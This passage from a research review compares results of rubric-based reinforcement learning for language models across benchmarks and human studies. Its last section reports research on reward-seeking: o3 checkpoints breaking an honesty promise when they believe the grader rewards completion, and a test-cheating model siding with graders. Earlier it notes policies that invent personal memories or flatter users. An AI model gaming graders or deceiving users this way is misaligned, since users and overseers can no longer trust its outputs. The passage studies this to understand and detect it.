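Weng and colleagues, who designed the reward that combines a rubric, an overall mark and code, tested Rubicon-preview under their own conditions. A dash means the team didn't report the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Huang and colleagues: before | After | Weng and colleagues: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
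| Creative Writing v3 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 77.3 | 82.1 |
| WritingBench | 75.7 | 80.1 | 74.4 | 77.7 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | – | – | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| IFEval | 83.6 | 81.7 | 85.4 | 82.7 |
| IFBench | – | – | 35.9 | 33.7 |

Both teams found the writing gains, using different model judges, and both found the loss on IFEval, where programs check whether responses follow exact instructions. Weng and colleagues' own policy, which started from the same model, improved on all five benchmarks. Its reward included code checks for exact instructions, which may explain why it avoided the loss, but the training data and methods also differed.

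Training that raises writing scores can also change a model in ways some users wouldn't want. In one published example, the prompt asks the model when in its life it has felt most alive. The original model replies that it has no such experiences and offers to help the user think about theirs. Rubicon-preview describes the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. Huang and colleagues present this as a more human-like style. Their rubric for that style calls for short, plain sentences and restrained emotion, yet the answer includes the line "My body was a symphony of ache". A user who asked the question seriously would get an invented memory. The published criteria reward an authentic voice but don't cover whether the story is true.

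### Judges without a rubric and human readers

Results from judges without a rubric are mixed. The model judges used by Mahmoud and colleagues mostly preferred the untrained model on medical tasks, while those in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* almost always preferred the trained model on writing tasks.

In a small test by Weng and colleagues, their 7-billion-parameter policy answered 150 prompts from writing and general chat benchmarks, once before training and once after. Four models and three people compared the answers without knowing which came from the trained policy. The table shows the majority verdicts.

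| Judges | Trained better | Tie | Untrained better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |

The three human judges found less difference between the answers than the model judges did. When they preferred one, they chose the trained policy's answer 85% of the time, about as often as the model judges (83%). The human judges weren't experts, and Weng and colleagues recruited them internally. The policy also wrote poorly before training, and its reward combined a rubric with other signals, so the result doesn't isolate the rubric's effect.

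Goel and colleagues ran a much more demanding human test. Their policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned to write research plans with a frozen copy of itself as the grader. The grader had an advantage over the policy because it had access to the rubric and a reference plan. It gave credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfied seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and using time and money efficiently. A plan of more than 750 words lost one point, equal to a perfect rubric score.

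Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared pairs of plans, one pair for each of 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes apiece, for a total of 225 hours.

| Question | Experts who preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| More thorough investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
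| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

This is the best evidence that rubric training can produce something experts value. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model 31 times and the original twice. The average rating rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts also marked the plans against the rubrics, which may have drawn their attention to what the rubrics reward. The study compares the trained model only with the original, so it can't show that rubrics work better than some other reward.

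The experts' low score for feasibility agrees with the ratings that Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model kept out of the reward, gave during training. Claude rated the plans as less and less efficient in cost and effort, while the policy's own grader rated them as more and more efficient. The two graders' overall scores began to diverge at around step 120, and Goel and colleagues used the policy from step 100. A stronger grader can thus give useful warning of a trend even when it is unreliable on single cases. In this study, a panel of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts' majority choices, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297.

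### Other subjects and kinds of task

Goel and colleagues also trained separate policies on medical papers and on recent preprints from eight scientific fields. The medical policy beat the original model by a relative 15% on machine-learning goals and 17.5% on the preprints, where it even beat the policy trained on them.

This test changed the subject but kept most of the grading the same. Llama 4 Maverick had extracted all the rubrics, and the panel applied the same seven guidelines in every field. One of the panel's three members, Claude Sonnet 4, had also helped select the training examples. An experiment with a 4-billion-parameter policy suggests what carried over. Each score is the share of criteria that Claude marked as satisfied.

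| Training | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference plans | 3.4% |
| Reward from the general guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Reward from the specific criteria only | 19.8% |
| Reward from both | 29.7% |

Half of the gain could be earned by following guidelines that aren't specific to any subject. A policy that learns to be specific and to justify its choices will earn credit in both medicine and physics. This transfer is useful to a developer if the guidelines also describe good work in the new field, but it doesn't show that the policy learned anything about physics from medical papers.

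Training a model on one kind of task can also make it worse at another. Huang and colleagues trained one copy of their model only on creative and empathetic tasks and another only on following instructions. The creative copy lost 6.0 points on Collie and 5.9 on IFEval, which both test how well a model follows exact instructions. The instruction-following copy lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional understanding. They call this the seesaw effect and say that training on both kinds of task at once often lowered overall performance, though their published comparison covers only the two separate runs. To address this, they trained in stages, first on following instructions, using programs and fixed rubrics, and then on open-ended tasks. The final model gained 4.5 points on Collie and lost 1.9 on IFEval.

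The surgery could run into the same problem. A policy trained to write warm, reassuring letters might start to exceed the 200-word limit, and a rubric about warmth would not detect this.

### Questions with an answer key

Bhattarai and colleagues used four tests with answer keys, none drawn from their training documents. Such tests need no grader, so a policy can't do well on them by matching a grader's preferences.

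| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (hard science questions) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

Both large gains are on GPQA, and they count as one result because the 198 Diamond questions are a subset of the Main set. GPQA offers four options per question, so the original model did no better than guessing. Perhaps it knew more than its score suggests but often failed to work through the question or commit to an option. Almost any training on complete answers could reduce those faults. The gain on Diamond is 16 questions, from a single training run. Bhattarai and colleagues didn't test their imitation-trained model on these benchmarks, and they didn't train a policy with a different reward.

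Other studies find smaller gains on Diamond. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used as its grader a small classifier that reads the internal signals of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training with this grader and Gunjal and colleagues' science rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's score from 33.5% to 38.8%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on the same collection with an ordinary grader, and its score rose from 41.1% to 44.7%. The starting scores of nominally the same model differ by 7.6 points, more than either gain, so the way a team runs the test affects the score at least as much as the training does.

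Rubicon-preview's score instead fell from 63.0% to 60.4%. Its developers highlight a rise from 77.5% to 81.7% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but with 30 problems in that contest, the gain amounts to little more than one problem. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the score fell from 63.8% to 59.4%. The average over five reasoning tests slipped from 73.8% to 73.4%. Training on writing and empathy seems to have left reasoning roughly unchanged.

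Two studies of agents had more positive results. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies that learned to research questions online also did well on academic multiple-choice tests. The best scored 57.3% on GPQA, 1.3 points above a rival web agent of the same size. But none of the three versions, which were trained with rubrics from different sources, led on every test. Mehta and colleagues used expert rubrics to train an agent in a simulated company. The agent gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tool-use benchmarks, where programs do much of the checking.

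### Would other training have done as well?

To show that a gain over the untrained model came from the rubric and not just from training, a study has to train a second policy on the same prompts with a different reward. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, using about 10,000 questions from science, finance and other subjects. Every question had a known answer, so they could compare a rubric with a program that checked only the final answer. For a third reward, a model compared each response with a reference and gave it one overall score. The table gives averages over 12 benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

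| Reward | 3-billion-parameter policy | 7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| Program checks the final answer | 42.9 | 52.3 |
| Overall mark | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Rubric | 43.6 | 53.7 |

The program alone produced about 90% of the smaller policy's gain and 85% of the larger one's. On GPQA Diamond, the larger policy rose from 29.3% to 35.4% with the program and to 36.4% with the rubric. Bhattarai and colleagues' eight-point gain on that benchmark could therefore come more from reinforcement learning in general than from rubrics, although the models and data differ. Bi and colleagues also tested the policies on medicine and computer science, which made up less than 1% of the training questions, and every method improved results on both.

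In these rubrics, criteria that checked facts and intermediate results accounted for most of the benefit. Adding criteria about the reasoning process raised the larger policy's average only from 53.5 to 53.7. Using the rubric as a source of hints helped more. The average rose to 55.8 when the policy also revised its best attempt after reading which criteria it had failed, and then learned from the revision.

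In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, rubrics also did slightly better than an overall mark on GPQA Diamond. Their lead might be larger for the patient's letter, because no program could supply the simplest of these alternatives there.

Some of the gains may also not require reinforcement learning. For each subject, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained one policy with rubric rewards and another to imitate responses published with RubricHub. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-4B.

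| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 49.2 | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 12.9 | 21.6 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench | 26.1 | 35.1 | 31.9 |
| ResearchQA | 51.8 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| MedQA (answer key) | 65.2 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (answer key) | 41.1 | 36.0 | 44.7 |

On the four open-ended tests, imitation did about as well as rubric rewards or better. On the physicians' separate criteria, the medical model trained by imitation scored higher than the untrained model, whereas rubric rewards had cut the score by more than half. Imitation lowered scores on both tests with an answer key, MedQA (medical exam questions) and GPQA (science questions). Rubric rewards lowered the MedQA score but raised the GPQA score. With a model twice as large, the MedQA score stayed level and the GPQA score rose by 6.9 points.

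The case for rubric rewards is therefore strongest in science, where many criteria state facts that also help with exam questions. In medicine, the policy trained with the same method learned to cover more of the rubric but did not get better at medical exams. Imitation isn't always an option, because it needs good responses to copy. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the reference plans were vague summaries, and imitating them made the policy much worse.

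### When the rule is the narrower reward

A policy can also overfit to a rule, and adding a rubric may help. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained policies to rewrite search queries. A program measured recall, the share of relevant passages that appear in the first *k* results. With this rule alone, a policy trained on the first 10 results and tested on the first 3 scored 2.96 points lower than one trained on the first 3, and lower than the untrained model. With added rubric terms for matching the user's intent, naming the right things and being specific, the gap between the two trained policies was 0.06 to 0.42 points.

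The rubric terms score the query itself and don't depend on *k*, which probably explains the difference. They didn't reduce the loss in the opposite direction, where policies trained on the first 3 results and tested on the first 10 lost about one point with every reward.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in long factual answers. Strict rewards for factual support worked well on the kind of prompts used in training but carried over poorly to others. A reward based only on a rubric did the reverse. Only one variant improved on the original model on both kinds of prompt for both model families. It combined a rubric with a factual term that lowered the reward for unsupported claims without setting it to zero. A strict gate on factual support may therefore reduce transfer. When the policy had to recall facts about people and things it had little information about,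 accuracy stayed near zero with every reward.

### Learning what graders want

Thousands of steps of training against graders could also spread the habit of working out what a grader rewards and doing it, even when the user or developer wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. Ordinary tests miss it because a reward-seeking model behaves like one that follows the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

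To separate the two, the researchers change what a model believes about its grader. They write many artificial documents and fine-tune two copies of the model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other version swaps these preferences. The researchers then give both copies the same task. They don't state the grader's preference in the prompt, though that would be simpler, because capable models often recognize this as a test and answer accordingly.

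Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, neither of which had gone through safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can complete its coding work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
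|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at nearly the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about completion changed its behavior little. The documents about honesty changed it almost completely. The checkpoint's honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would be rewarded.

A second experiment used 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. As training progressed, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the effect changed comparatively little, so training had not simply made the model more suggestible. The strength of the trend varied from test to test. Because the researchers chose tasks that force a conflict, these rates don't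 predict how often conflicts would arise in ordinary use.

Reading a model's reasoning would catch only some reward-seeking. On tests for this behavior, the two checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39% to 42%.

Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. On tasks outside that training, changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training to game one simple check apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which training on open reward hacking led to other misbehavior on unrelated prompts.

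None of this is direct evidence about rubrics. Højmark and colleagues describe the o3 run as reinforcement learning for capabilities, and the grader in their documents is for verifiable rewards. The gpt-oss model learned to cheat tests rather than to satisfy a list of criteria.

Rubric training might encourage the same habit, since the policy never sees the criteria and gets more reward if it guesses them. Some rubric-trained policies do write for the grader. A policy trained by He and colleagues wrote that it had followed all instructions, and Huang and colleagues had to give zero reward to responses that praised the user's question or themselves. But a policy can learn such phrases by trial and error without any concept of a grader, and if it did have that concept, penalizing the phrases would not remove it.

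Højmark and colleagues' method could settle the question for a particular policy. The surgery could teach one copy of its trained model that graders reward long lists of side effects and another copy that graders penalize them, then ask both for the same letter. If the model ignored such beliefs before rubric training but followed them afterwards, the training would have taught it to write for graders.
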